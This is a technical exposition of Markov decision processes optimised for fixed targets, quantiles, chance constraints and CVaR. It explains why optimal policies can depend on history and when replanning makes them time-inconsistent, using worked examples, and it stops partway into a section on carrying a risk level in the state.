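# Time inconsistency and history dependence of policies that are optimal for targets and risk limits

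## Basic terms for targets, risk limits and plans

An agent that makes a series of choices under uncertainty, whether a person or a program, can aim for the best result on average. It can also aim to reach a set target, such as a sum of money by the end of the year, or to do as well as it can while keeping the chance of failure below a limit. Targets and risk limits complicate planning in two ways. The best next action may depend on what has happened so far as well as on the agent's current situation, which is called history dependence. An agent that plans again halfway through may also prefer to depart from its original plan, which is called time inconsistency. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

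Xu and Mannor motivate the study of targets in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* with the example of a driver on the way to the airport, who cares less about the expected length of the journey than about catching the plane. Suppose the gate closes in 60 minutes. The first stretch of road takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability and ends at a junction. From there, the main road always takes 30 minutes, while a shortcut takes 15 minutes with probability 0.6 and 60 minutes with probability 0.4. A driver who reaches the junction after 20 minutes should take the main road, which is certain to be fast enough. A driver who reaches it after 40 minutes no longer has time for the main road and should take the shortcut, which has a 60% chance of being fast enough. The best choice at the junction therefore depends on how long the first stretch took.

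### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. At each step t the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, which together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Those probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached s. In the example, the states are home, the junction and the airport, the actions are roads, and the reward for each stretch is minus the number of minutes it takes. The total reward, X, is the sum over all steps, so a 55-minute drive has X = −55. X is random, and its distribution depends on how the agent chooses actions.

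A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, meaning the step number. The minutes on the driver's watch count as reward, not time. Since the driver always reaches the junction at the same step, a Markov policy has to pick the same road there whether the driver is early or late. A history-dependent policy may use the full record hₜ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, …, sₜ) of states, actions and rewards so far. Either kind of policy can be deterministic, or it can be randomised, so that the agent draws its action by lottery.

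### Three objectives besides the average

The driver has four deterministic policies, and the first two in the table are Markov.

| Road after a 20-minute start | Road after a 40-minute start | Expected minutes | Chance of arriving within 60 | Arrival time met with 80% probability | Arrival time met with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | Main road | 60 | 50% | 70 min | 70 min |
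| Shortcut | Shortcut | 63 | 60% | 80 min | 100 min |
| Main road | Shortcut | 61.5 | 80% | 55 min | 100 min |
| Shortcut | Main road | 61.5 | 30% | 70 min | 80 min |

Ordinary MDP theory maximises E[X], the expected total reward, and so favours the main road throughout. The fixed-target objective replaces the average with a probability:

maximise P(X ≥ τ), for a level τ set at the start.

With τ = −60, the best policy is to take the main road when early and the shortcut when late. This gives an 80% chance of catching the plane, while no Markov policy gives more than 60%.

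The quantile objective turns this around. The agent fixes a probability α and looks for the best result it can count on with that probability:

maximise the level q for which P(X ≥ q) ≥ α.

At α = 0.8 the driver can promise to arrive within 55 minutes, again by switching roads when late. At α = 0.9 the best promise is 70 minutes, which requires never taking the shortcut. In finance this quantity is called value-at-risk. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, count from the bottom of the distribution, so the result an agent reaches or exceeds with probability 95% is, ties aside, its value-at-risk at the 5% level. They also prove that if one policy has value-at-risk λ at some level, another policy has a higher one exactly when its probability of ending at or below λ is smaller than that level. An agent can therefore find the best quantile by solving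 a series of fixed-target problems, raising the target until no policy exceeds it with high enough probability.

The last objective keeps the average and adds a chance constraint, a ceiling on the probability of failure:

maximise E[X] subject to P(failure) ≤ δ.

Failure can mean a total below some level or an event such as a crash. If it means missing the plane and δ = 0.2, the driver must switch roads when late, which adds 1.5 minutes to the expected travel time. At δ = 0.35, the best policy when late is to toss a fair coin between the two roads, which makes the chance of missing the plane exactly 35% and cuts the expected time to 60.75 minutes. Xu and Mannor prove that randomising never helps with a fixed target, because the success probability of a randomised policy is a weighted average of the success probabilities of deterministic ones, so the best of those does at least as well. They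 also find that the optimal policy under a chance constraint may be randomised.

### Bellman's principle of optimality

How much of the past does an agent need? In the standard theory the current state is enough, and the reason goes back to Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first state and the first decisions were, the decisions that remain must form an optimal policy for the state those first decisions produced. For expected total reward the principle becomes an equation. Write Vₜ(s) for the most that an agent in state s at step t can expect to collect from then on, and r(s, a) for the expected immediate reward. Then

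Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V is zero after the last step. Starting at the end and working backwards, the agent finds the best action for every state and step. This procedure is dynamic programming.

The equation works because of two features of an expected sum. First, if the agent has already collected c, its expected total is c plus the expected rewards to come. Since c is the same whatever the agent does next, it doesn't affect the choice. At the junction, the main road is three minutes faster in expectation than the shortcut, whether 20 minutes have passed or 40. Second, the expected total at the start is a probability-weighted average over the possible future branches. A better continuation in one branch can only raise that average and doesn't affect the other branches, so the agent can optimise each state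 separately. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, make the same point by noting that the probabilities of starting in one state or another change the optimal cost but not the optimal rule.

The first of these features doesn't hold for a target, because the event "c plus future reward is at least τ" still depends on c after c is subtracted from both sides. For quantiles, the second doesn't hold either. Under the policy that switches roads when late, the arrival time met with 80% probability is 50 minutes if the start is quick and 100 if it is slow, but 55 for the whole drive, which is far from the average of the two. With a chance constraint, the branches share one risk allowance, so the risk that the agent takes in one branch leaves less for the others.

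### Putting history into the state

The usual fix is to use an augmented state, which combines the current state with the part of the history that the objective depends on. For a fixed target, Xu and Mannor use the pair (s, C), where C is the reward collected so far. Xia and Pan instead add the remaining goal, which holds the same information once the target is known. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) applies the technique to costs by adding the accumulated cost to the state. For quantiles, the extra variable can instead be a quantile level, which the agent in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) adjusts as it goes.

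With the extra variable, dynamic programming works again for a fixed target, by a recursion over state and required reward. Whether a policy is "Markov" or "history-dependent" depends on how the state is defined. A rule for "junction, 40 minutes gone" is Markov on the augmented state but history-dependent on the original one. White (1988), in *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes*, notes the extreme case, in which one puts all relevant information about the past into the state and the state becomes the history. This is rarely practical. Even adding only the running total C can multiply the number of states by up to 2TK + 1 over T steps, if rewards are whole numbers between −K and K. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines summaries of the history that are determined by the agent's preferences and may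 be much smaller than the full record.

### Re-solving and time consistency

Re-solving means planning again from the current state with the original target or limit unchanged. If the target is on total reward, the reward the agent has already collected still counts toward it. For example, a driver who must reach a gate before it closes has the same deadline after replanning. If the risk limit is 5%, the rest of the task also gets a 5% limit.

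Time consistency means that a plan that is optimal at the start is still optimal when the agent solves the same kind of problem again later. Carpentier and colleagues note that nobody then has to question the original strategy. In *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, Osogami and Morimura (2021) regard time consistency as a minimal requirement for rational decisions. They show that an agent that keeps taking the optimal action for a time-inconsistent problem can end up with a return that is surely worse than the return from suboptimal actions.

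A policy can still use history. The driver who plans to take the shortcut only when late has a history-dependent policy for a fixed target. If the driver reaches the junction with 20 minutes left and works out again which road gives the best chance of catching the plane, the answer is the shortcut, as planned. The plan already included an instruction for each case, so following it is not a change of mind. In his survey, White likewise lists history independence and the principle of optimality as separate properties, either of which may fail.

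In the reverse case, a person abandons a plan that does not depend on the past, even though nothing is uncertain. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who discounts future pleasures by their distance from the present. Suppose the weights are 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after, and the choice is between 10 units of consumption in 1957 and 15 in 1958. In 1956 the person plans to wait, because the weighted value is 6 for waiting and 5 for consuming in 1957. By 1957 these values have become 7.5 and 10, so the person drops the plan, although nothing unforeseen has happened. Strotz showed that in this model a person who reconsiders a plan will keep to it only if they discount at a constant rate, because then the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they draw nearer.

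A risk limit can produce both effects at once. Under the optimal plan, the driver with δ = 0.2 misses the plane with probability 0 after a quick start and 0.4 after a slow one, which average to the permitted 0.2. Each of these probabilities is a residual risk limit, the failure probability that the original plan allows from a given later situation onward. If a late driver re-solves the problem with the original limit of 0.2, neither road meets that limit, because the main road is sure to fail and the shortcut fails 40% of the time.

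Whether a plan is time consistent also depends on which problem the agent will solve later and with what information. Carpentier and colleagues show that the same sequence of problems can be consistent for one choice of state variable and inconsistent for another. The risk measure matters too. For a given policy, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs risk measures, applied stage by stage in a nested formula, that make the policy time consistent.

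### Where the problems came from

Economists and operations researchers arrived at these questions separately. In the mid-1950s Strotz asked whether a person free to reconsider a plan will follow it, and described how someone who foresees abandoning a plan might respond. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, addressed planning over time under uncertainty with an industrial example. Their method first finds the best probability distributions, then looks for decision rules that come as close to them as possible. By 1963 Cyrus Derman had applied bounds on the probability of failure to the replacement of deteriorating equipment. Work on MDPs with threshold probabilities followed in the 1980s. White cites working papers by Mordechai Henig on target and percentile criteria in routing, a 1985 doctoral thesis by Bouakiz, and White's own report on minimising the probability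 of a low total. White derived the optimality equation for discounted rewards in *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (1993), and Bouakiz and Kebir (1995), in *Target-level criterion in Markov decision processes*, characterised the best achievable probability over an infinite horizon. In 1999 Wu and Lin corrected flaws in the earlier work. Kira and Fujita report in *各期間毎に目標をもつ多段決定過程*, a Japanese paper on decision processes with a target in every period, that Wu and Lin also showed that for finite horizons some deterministic policy that is Markov on the enlarged state space is optimal. Xu and Mannor overlooked this line of work when they wrote in 2011 that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied the finite-horizon and discounted cases.

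## Why the best action depends on reward already collected

An agent with a fixed target maximises the expected value of a step utility. Let u(x) be 1 if the total reward x is at least the target τ, and 0 if it is lower. The expected value of u(X) is then P(X ≥ τ), which is the fixed-target objective. The agent gains nothing by exceeding the target, and a large shortfall is no worse than a small one. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats the step as one of a family of utilities of total reward, which also includes the linear one.

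The shape of the utility determines whether the agent has to remember the reward it has collected. Suppose it has collected 5 and must choose between two continuations with random future rewards Y and Z. With a linear utility, the 5 makes no difference, as the previous section explained. With an exponential utility such as −e⁻ˣ, the 5 multiplies both expected utilities by e⁻⁵, which leaves their order unchanged. With a step utility with target τ, the agent compares P(Y ≥ τ − 5) with P(Z ≥ τ − 5), and replacing the 5 with a different number can reverse their order. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Marthe and colleagues that, in problems with a finite horizon and no discounting, dynamic programming on the original states can optimise only linear and exponential utilities.

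### A recursion over the reward still needed

For a target, one extra number is enough. From here on, c stands for the reward still needed, which is τ at the start. Each reward r changes it to c − r, so a loss raises it, and a negative c means that the agent is above the target with something to spare. Let Fₜ(s, c) be the highest probability of success for an agent that is in state s at step t and still needs c. If the process ends at step T, then

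Fₜ(s, c) = maxₐ E[ Fₜ₊₁(s′, c − r) ],

F_T(s, c) = 1 if c ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The maximum runs over the actions a available in s. The expectation E averages over the possible next states s′ and rewards r after the action.

Bellman's equation for expected reward adds the immediate reward at each step. Here rewards only change c, and the only payoff is 1 for finishing with c at or below zero. The recursion is therefore the ordinary Bellman equation for a larger MDP whose states are the pairs (s, c). Backward induction is valid because the probability of success, like an expected total, is a weighted average over the possible outcomes of each action.

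If rewards can be negative, the agent has to keep tracking c after it reaches zero, since a later loss may push it back up. The calculation is simpler when the running total moves in only one direction. In *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham consider problems such as a delivery with a strict deadline, where the extra number is the unused part of a cost budget. Costs are never negative, so the budget never grows. One of their algorithms starts from a budget of zero and works upwards, finding the best action for every budget up to the original one, which is useful if the limit changes during the trip.

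### Xu and Mannor's example in full

Xu and Mannor give an example with two stages. In the first, the agent has no choice and receives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal odds. In the second, action a always gives 0, while action b gives +1 or −2 with equal odds. The agent succeeds if its total reward is at least 0.

The reward still needed is 0 at the start, and either −1 or 1 at the second stage. The last step of the recursion covers these two values and all others:

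| Reward still needed at the second stage | Chance of success with a | Chance of success with b | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or less | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Above −2, up to 0 | 1 | 0.5 | a |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | b |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | Either |

An agent that won the first stage needs −1 and should take a, which makes success certain. An agent that lost it needs 1 and should take b, which succeeds half the time. The best chance of success at the start is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

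An agent that looks only at the state can't tell the two cases apart. Always taking a succeeds exactly when the agent won the first stage, and always taking b succeeds exactly when b pays +1. Each has probability 0.5.

| Action when ahead | Action when behind | Chance of success | Expected total | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| b | b | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| a | b | 0.75 | −0.25 | −3 |
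| b | a | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

Action b loses 0.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward never takes it. An agent with a target takes it when behind, because the safe action is then certain to miss the target. This raises its chance of success by 25 percentage points, but lowers its expected reward by 0.25 and gives it a one-in-four chance of ending at −3.

The best action depends on whether the safe action is still enough, and it can change more than once as c rises. Hou and colleagues describe an agent that can take riskier actions while its accumulated cost is small but should avoid them as it nears the threshold. This is nearly the opposite of gambling more the further behind it is, and both patterns appear in the first table. With 2 or more to spare, the gamble is harmless. With less to spare, it endangers a success that the safe action would secure. If the agent is slightly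 short, the gamble is its only chance, and if it is further short, no action can help.

### How much history is enough, and when a lottery helps

Xu and Mannor prove that the agent can't do better by remembering more, such as the order in which its rewards came. On the augmented states, they define a new MDP that gives a reward of 1 at the last stage if the total meets the target. Any policy for the original problem, even one that uses the full history, is also a policy for the new MDP, where its expected reward equals its probability of meeting the target. Some deterministic Markov policy achieves at least as much expected reward as any history-dependent one, so the agent needs only the time, the original state and the total so far. Two agents for which these three things are the same have the same best options, even if one collected its total all at once and the other in small steps.

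The theorem assumes whole-number rewards. Xu and Mannor round other rewards down to multiples of a small δ. Over T steps the rounding removes less than Tδ, so the policy they compute reaches the target τ at least as often as any policy reaches the slightly higher τ + Tδ. A smaller δ tightens the guarantee but adds states to a problem that is already NP-hard.

A lottery never helps with a fixed target, but it can help under a chance constraint, as it did for the late driver. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example wants the highest expected total but must reach 0 with probability at least 0.6. Always taking a reaches 0 with probability only 0.5. The only deterministic policy that meets the requirement takes a when ahead and b when behind, and its expected total is −0.25. If the agent instead uses a lottery when behind, taking b with probability 0.4 and a otherwise, its chance of success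 is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6, which just meets the requirement, and its expected total rises to −0.1.

Xu and Mannor prove the general case by giving the new MDP two payoffs at the last stage. The first is the total, and the second is 1 if the total meets the target and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises the expected value of the first while keeping the expected value of the second above the required probability. This is a standard constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve. It always has an optimal policy that uses only the time, the state and the total so far, though the policy may have to choose some actions at random.

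### Targets with discounted rewards

Many models discount future rewards, so that a reward i steps away counts only γⁱ times its size, with γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent needs a discounted total of c and receives r immediately. If G′ is the discounted total of everything that follows, valued at the next step, success requires r + γG′ ≥ c. Rearranging gives G′ ≥ (c − r)/γ, so the new requirement is

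c′ = (c − r)/γ.

Moritz (2014), in *Target Value Criterion in Markov Decision Processes*, uses this update for processes that have a fixed chance of ending at each step, and proves that some deterministic policy based on the state and the remaining target is optimal. Ávila Pires and colleagues use the same update with the sign reversed and call the extra variable "stock". Applying it t times gives

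cₜ = γ⁻ᵗ (τ − r₀ − γr₁ − … − γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁).

The bracket is the shortfall valued at the start, and the factor γ⁻ᵗ converts it into the larger amount the agent must earn from step t onwards.

The division by γ makes an unmet target grow. With γ = 0.9 and a target of 10, an agent that earns nothing needs 11.1 after one step and 28.7 after ten. An agent that earns 1 at every step still needs 10 each time, because (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10. If the agent can earn at most 2 per step, it can collect at most 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 from any point onwards. Seven steps without reward raise the requirement to 20.9 and put the target permanently out of reach, though none of those steps would have done so alone. A surplus grows in the same way, because later losses also count for less.

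For expected totals, a discount factor of 0.9 is interchangeable with a 10% chance that the process ends after each step. This equivalence fails for targets, although Moritz asserts that it holds. At γ = 0.9, an endless stream of rewards of 1 has a discounted total of 10, so it is certain to meet a target of 9. If the stream is undiscounted but has a 10% chance of ending after each reward, its expected total is still 10, but it reaches 9 only 43% of the time. The chance of reaching a target depends on the whole distribution of totals, which differs between the two processes even though the average is the same.

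An infinite horizon adds another difficulty because there is no last step from which to work backwards. A function equal to 0 everywhere also satisfies the recursion, and Bouakiz and Kebir characterise the best achievable probability as a maximal solution. Even an agent that knows the right probabilities can go wrong. In an example by Ávila Pires and colleagues, the agent can either wait for a reward of 0 or finish for a reward of 1, and it succeeds if its discounted total is above zero. A discounted 1 is still positive, so at every step waiting once more looks as good as finishing, and an agent that breaks the tie by waiting never finishes. This happens because the utility jumps at zero. The discounted reward shrinks smoothly towards zero as finishing is delayed, but the chance of success drops from 1 to 0 only in the limit.

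### Playing to win in timed games

How much does an agent gain by keeping track of its total? McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked this out for a simplified model of robot soccer. A match lasts 120 steps, and at each step the team chooses one of three plays:

| Play | Team scores | Opponent scores | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
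| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the end condition of the recursion has three values instead of the two for a simple target. A team that maximises its expected goal difference always chooses the balanced play. It wins 44.2% of matches, loses 44.2% and ties the rest. The optimal policy for match results wins about 50%, loses 35% and ties 15%. Under this policy, the team attacks if it is behind near the end of the match and defends if it is ahead. As time runs out, a smaller lead or deficit is enough to make it switch.

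With either of those plays, the team concedes more goals than it scores on average. It still wins more matches than it loses, so its average losing margin is larger than its average winning margin. The agent in Xu and Mannor's example makes the same trade-off, succeeding more often but sometimes ending at −3.

McMillen and Veloso then generated 5,000 random games in which the opponent was the stronger side. For each play, they drew the opponent's scoring chance from between 0 and 50% and set the team's own chance at 90 to 100% of that. The policies that maximised goal difference had an average result of −0.0659, so the team lost more often than it won. When the team took the score and the time into account, the average rose to 0.1971. These gains assume that the opponent never changes strategy during the match, a limitation McMillen and Veloso acknowledge. A real opponent with a lead to protect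 presumably would change strategy.

Most of the benefit of taking the score into account comes late in the match. On 60 of the random games, the full optimal policy averaged 0.1699. A team that ignored the score until the last 80 steps still averaged 0.1612, and computing its policy required 19,200 augmented states instead of 43,200. A team that could change its play only every 15 steps averaged just 0.0957.

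### Machines and airline seats

A policy that is best for one target may be poor for another. Xu and Mannor simulated the maintenance of a machine with four levels of wear over 20 steps. Replacing the machine has a random cost, while leaving it alone is free but lets it wear further. They computed one policy that minimised expected cost and five that each maximised the chance of keeping the total cost within a different limit (5, 6, 7, 8 or 9). In 1,000 runs of each policy, each of these five did best at the limit it was computed for.

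*Risk Minimizing Strategies for Revenue Management Problems with Target Values* (Koenig and Meissner, 2009) examines how much expected revenue such policies give up. An airline accepts or refuses booking requests at different fares. The state includes the number of unsold seats and the current request, and the paper adds the revenue still needed to reach the target. In the simplest case, one seat and two sales periods remain, and the target is 200. In the first period, requests at 200 and at 100 each have a 20% chance of arriving; in the second, the chances are 10% and 15%. Accepting any request yields the highest expected revenue, 81, but misses the target 74% of the time. Accepting only requests at 200 reduces the chance of missing the target to 72% but lowers expected revenue to 56.

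A simulation of a flight with ten seats, 30 periods and four fares ran each policy 10,000 times. The policy that maximised expected revenue earned 1,406 on average.

| Target | Target policy misses it | Revenue-maximising policy misses it | Average revenue under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 8.7% | 14.6% | 1,325 |
| 1,400 | 34.7% | 43.0% | 1,347 |
| 1,600 | 74.5% | 84.0% | 1,232 |

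The averages would probably be lower still if the airline had pursued only the target. Once it reaches the target, every later decision is equally good by that standard, so Koenig and Meissner had the policy maximise expected revenue from then on.

The effect of ignoring large shortfalls is clearest in the worst outcomes. The policy for a target of 1,400 earned an average of 777 in its worst 5% of runs. Koenig and Meissner compared it with a mildly risk-averse policy based on an exponential utility, which doesn't require the airline to keep track of its revenue. That policy averaged 943 in its worst 5% of runs and 1,405 overall. With a target of 1,000, the average over the worst 5% was 976. Someone who chooses a target out of caution may therefore get a policy that protects less against very low revenue, especially if the target is high.

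### Training agents on the augmented state

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows all the probabilities, but in reinforcement learning an agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward. Since the augmented problem is an ordinary MDP, standard learning methods apply. In *R2L*, Farhi (2025) gives the agent the current state and the return it still needs, and rewards it with 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. Farhi trains it with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action, and with Dueling Double DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network.

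The test problem is to reach a destination on a square grid of roads within a time budget, when the travel time on each road is random. On a 5-by-5 grid, the agent learns to go down from the central junction if it has less than about 17 time units left and right if it has more. Farhi interprets the downward route as shorter but riskier and the rightward route as longer but more reliable. In one example, increasing the budget from 80 to 90 raises the chance of arriving on time from 0.36 to 0.84. The neural version took 44 minutes to train on a 10-by-10 grid and about 16.5 hours on a 60-by-60 grid. Farhi leaves the comparison with existing routing algorithms to future work.

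However, R2L doesn't handle discounting correctly. Farhi subtracts each reward from the required return without dividing by γ, and multiplies the probability of success by γ at every step. This matches the original target problem only when γ = 1, but the experiments used 0.99. Each additional road therefore lowers a route's score by 1%, whatever its travel time. A route of eight roads with a 94% chance of success scores 0.867, while a route of ten roads with a 95% chance scores 0.859, so the agent would choose the less reliable route. Setting γ to 1 would remove this bias, and the problem doesn't require discounting because a trip with a time budget always ends.

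The extra input also lets one trained agent pursue many targets. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural network on both the game state and the stock, using objectives such as staying as close as possible to a given score. In the Atari game Pong, they made the same agent aim for different final scores by changing only the initial stock.

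## Which target objectives let an agent keep its plan

If an agent keeps its original target and counts the reward it has already collected, it will never improve on the rest of its original plan by replanning, because a chance of success is an expectation.

### Why a fixed target is time consistent

Let π be a plan that maximises P(X ≥ τ), where X is the total reward from the start, and let h run over the possible histories up to some later step. Under π,

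P(X ≥ τ) = Σ P(h) · P(X ≥ τ | h).

Suppose that after one of these histories, h*, the agent plans again and finds a continuation that raises its chance of success from p to p′. A new plan could use this continuation after h* and follow π otherwise. The two plans agree until h* occurs, so the agent reaches h* with the same probability, and the other terms of the sum stay the same. The new plan's chance of success is therefore higher than π's by P(h*) · (p′ − p). But π is optimal, so no such continuation exists after any history that can occur under π.

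In Xu and Mannor's two-stage example, the agent needs a total of at least 0 and plans to take the safe action a after a win and the gamble b after a loss. If it replans after a loss, a is sure to miss the target and b reaches it half the time, so the agent still takes b.

The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities only on history that its plan already allowed for. A driver who learns of a road closure that the original model ruled out may well change route. The proof holds for any expected utility of total reward, such as the win, tie and loss values in McMillen and Veloso's soccer model, and not only for the probability that the total exceeds some level. It also holds for any definition of success that the complete history determines.

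Boda and Filar (2006), in *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, took their definition of time consistency from Bellman's principle of optimality. They showed that their target-percentile measure, which is based on the probability of missing a fixed target, is time consistent, and gave an example in which conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst share of cases, is not. They then used the target-percentile measure to build multi-stage versions of value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk.

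### Resetting or raising the target

An agent loses this guarantee if it resets its running total to zero partway through. Suppose that at the second stage of Xu and Mannor's example, the agent aims only for a total of at least 0 from that stage on. Action a is certain to meet this new target and b meets it half the time, so the agent always takes a. This agrees with the plan after a win, but after a loss it fixes the overall total at −1 and gives up a 50% chance of meeting the original target. The overall chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

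Resetting the target removes the history dependence, because this agent's choice at the second stage depends only on the current state and not on what it has already earned. However, the reset also introduces time inconsistency.

Raising the target after a success can do similar damage. Suppose an agent wins the first stage and then raises its target from 0 to 2. Action a would leave it at 1, so it takes b, and half the time it falls to −1. If it also takes b after a loss, as planned, its chance of reaching the original target of 0 is again 0.5, and its expected total drops from −0.25 to −0.5. Raising the target only to 1 would change nothing, because a would still reach it.

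An agent that has met its target can switch to a new objective without harm if it can't fall back below that target. In Koenig and Meissner's airline simulation, the policy switched to maximising expected revenue once it had reached its target. Further sales could only add revenue, so the switch could not undo that success. By contrast, an agent that is ahead in Xu and Mannor's example can still fall below 0.

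An agent can also keep its plan when its target rises by a known rule. If the agent knows from the start that it must reach 2 after a win and 0 after a loss, success is well defined for every complete history, and the proof applies. The agent plans to take b in both cases and later does so. Time inconsistency can arise when the target changes in a way the original plan did not account for.

### How a quantile objective leads an agent to change its plan

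With a quantile objective, an agent can abandon its plan even if nobody changes its instructions. Suppose an agent is waiting for news that will be bad with probability 0.2, in which case it gets 0. If the news is good, it chooses between A, which pays 10 for certain, and B, which pays 12 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The agent wants the highest payoff level that it can reach with probability at least 0.8.

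| When the agent plans | What it compares | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | Level reached with probability 0.8 | 10 | 0 | A |
| After good news | Level reached with probability 0.8 | 10 | 12 | B |
| Before the news | Chance of reaching 10 | 80% | 64% | A |
| After good news | Chance of reaching 10 | 100% | 80% | A |

Before the news, the agent can accept a 20% chance of falling short, and bad news alone accounts for all of it, so the agent plans to choose A after good news. If it applies the same 0.8 requirement again once good news arrives, it can accept a further 20% chance of falling short, and it chooses B. It then ends with 12 in 64% of cases and with 0 in the other 36%. The level it reaches with probability 0.8 is therefore 0, whereas keeping to A would have made it 10. The same reversal occurs for any required probability above 0.64 and up to 0.8. An agent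 with a fixed target of 10 prefers A both before and after the news.

*Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) finds that investors are also time-inconsistent when they maximise a quantile of final wealth, because time passes between their evaluation and the date the wealth counts. An earlier model avoided the inconsistency by applying the quantile to one period at a time.

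*Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) likewise replaces the quantile of the total with a recursive one. At each step, the investor maximises the quantile of the current payoff plus the value of continuing, where that value is itself a quantile. This is time consistent, but it is a different objective from the quantile of the total. In the news example, continuing after good news is worth 12, because B reaches 12 with probability 0.8. Good news also has probability 0.8, so the recursion values the whole problem at 12. The agent plans to choose B from the start and keeps to that plan, but it receives 12 only 64% of the time.

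### Finding the right target for a quantile

Xia and Pan solve the original quantile problem through a series of fixed-target problems. Their algorithm starts with any policy and its quantile, λ, and finds the policy with the smallest probability of ending at or below λ. If this probability is below the permitted level, the new policy replaces the old one and the step repeats. Otherwise the old policy is optimal and the algorithm stops. Each replacement strictly raises the quantile, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm must eventually stop. Solving a separate problem for every possible total would also work, but the number of totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

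Applying the algorithm to the news example requires raising the permitted probability slightly, for example from 0.2 to 0.21. Xia and Pan define the quantile as the lowest value that the total stays at or below with at least the permitted probability. Under A, the total is 0 with probability exactly 0.2, so a permitted probability of 0.2 would give A a quantile of 0.

Suppose the algorithm starts with B, whose quantile is 0. The probability of ending at or below 0 is 0.36 with B and 0.2 with A. Since 0.2 is below 0.21, A replaces B and raises the quantile to 10. The algorithm then looks for a policy that exceeds 10. B has the smallest probability of ending at or below 10, but that probability is 0.36, which is too high, so the algorithm stops and keeps A. In this last fixed-target problem the optimal policy is B, since only B can exceed 10. Xia and Pan therefore instead use the optimal policy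 for exceeding the next lower possible total, which here means reaching 10.

The agent can therefore follow an optimal quantile plan by treating it as a plan for a fixed target. If it remembers the target of 10 and its reward so far, the consistency proof applies and it keeps A. If it remembers only the 0.8 and recalculates the target after good news, it raises the target from 10 to 12, and this change causes the quantile objective's inconsistency.

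Some quantile objectives avoid the problem. Xia and Pan also study the quantile of the reward per step under a process's long-run distribution, assuming that for every stationary policy this distribution is the same wherever the process starts. In that case, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. An agent that repeats the optimization later faces the same task, because neither its current state nor its past rewards affect the long-run distribution.

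### Conditional value-at-risk

A quantile ignores how bad the results below it are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α takes them into account, because it is the average total over the worst share α of cases. CVaR is still not time consistent. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) give an example in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that shows why, although they built it for a different purpose.

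The process starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a gamble, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it receives 10. Suppose the agent maximises CVaR at level 0.75.

| When the agent plans | CVaR with the safe action | CVaR with the gamble | Choice |
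|---|---|---|---|
| Before it knows the state | 3.3 | 0 | Safe |
| In the first state | 0 | 20 | Gamble |

Before the agent knows its state, the worst 75% of cases are mostly the gamble's losses and the payments of 10. They include only a sixth of the cases in which the gamble pays 100. Once the agent knows it is in the first state, the payments of 10 are no longer possible, so the worst 75% include more than half of the cases that pay 100.

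As with the quantile, the agent can keep to its plan by remembering a number. CVaR also equals

max over z of { z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / α }.

For a fixed z, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below z. This is an expected utility of the total, so the consistency proof applies. The best z at the start is 10. With that z, the expected shortfall in the first state is 10 with the safe action and 24 with the gamble, so the agent keeps the safe action. It switches only if it chooses z again, in which case the best value is 100.

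Few risk measures let the agent apply the same kind of measure at every stage without changing the original problem. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* cites results on coherent risk measures, a class defined by four axioms, one of which implies that pooling two risks never makes them worse. Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, just the expectation and the worst case have a stage-by-stage form built from measures of the same class.

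Even when an agent maximizes its worst-case total, an optimal plan may not stay optimal. In the news example, the worst total is 0 whether the agent plans A or B, so both plans are optimal at the start. After good news, A guarantees 10 but B could still yield 0, so an agent that had planned B would switch. A plan that maximizes the chance of success stays optimal, because any improvement after a possible history would raise the overall chance.

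### Carrying a risk level in the state

Many researchers have tried to avoid tracking the running total by adding a risk level to the state instead. A risk level lies between 0 and 1, while totals may have no convenient bounds. They also expected one calculation to give the best policy for every starting level.

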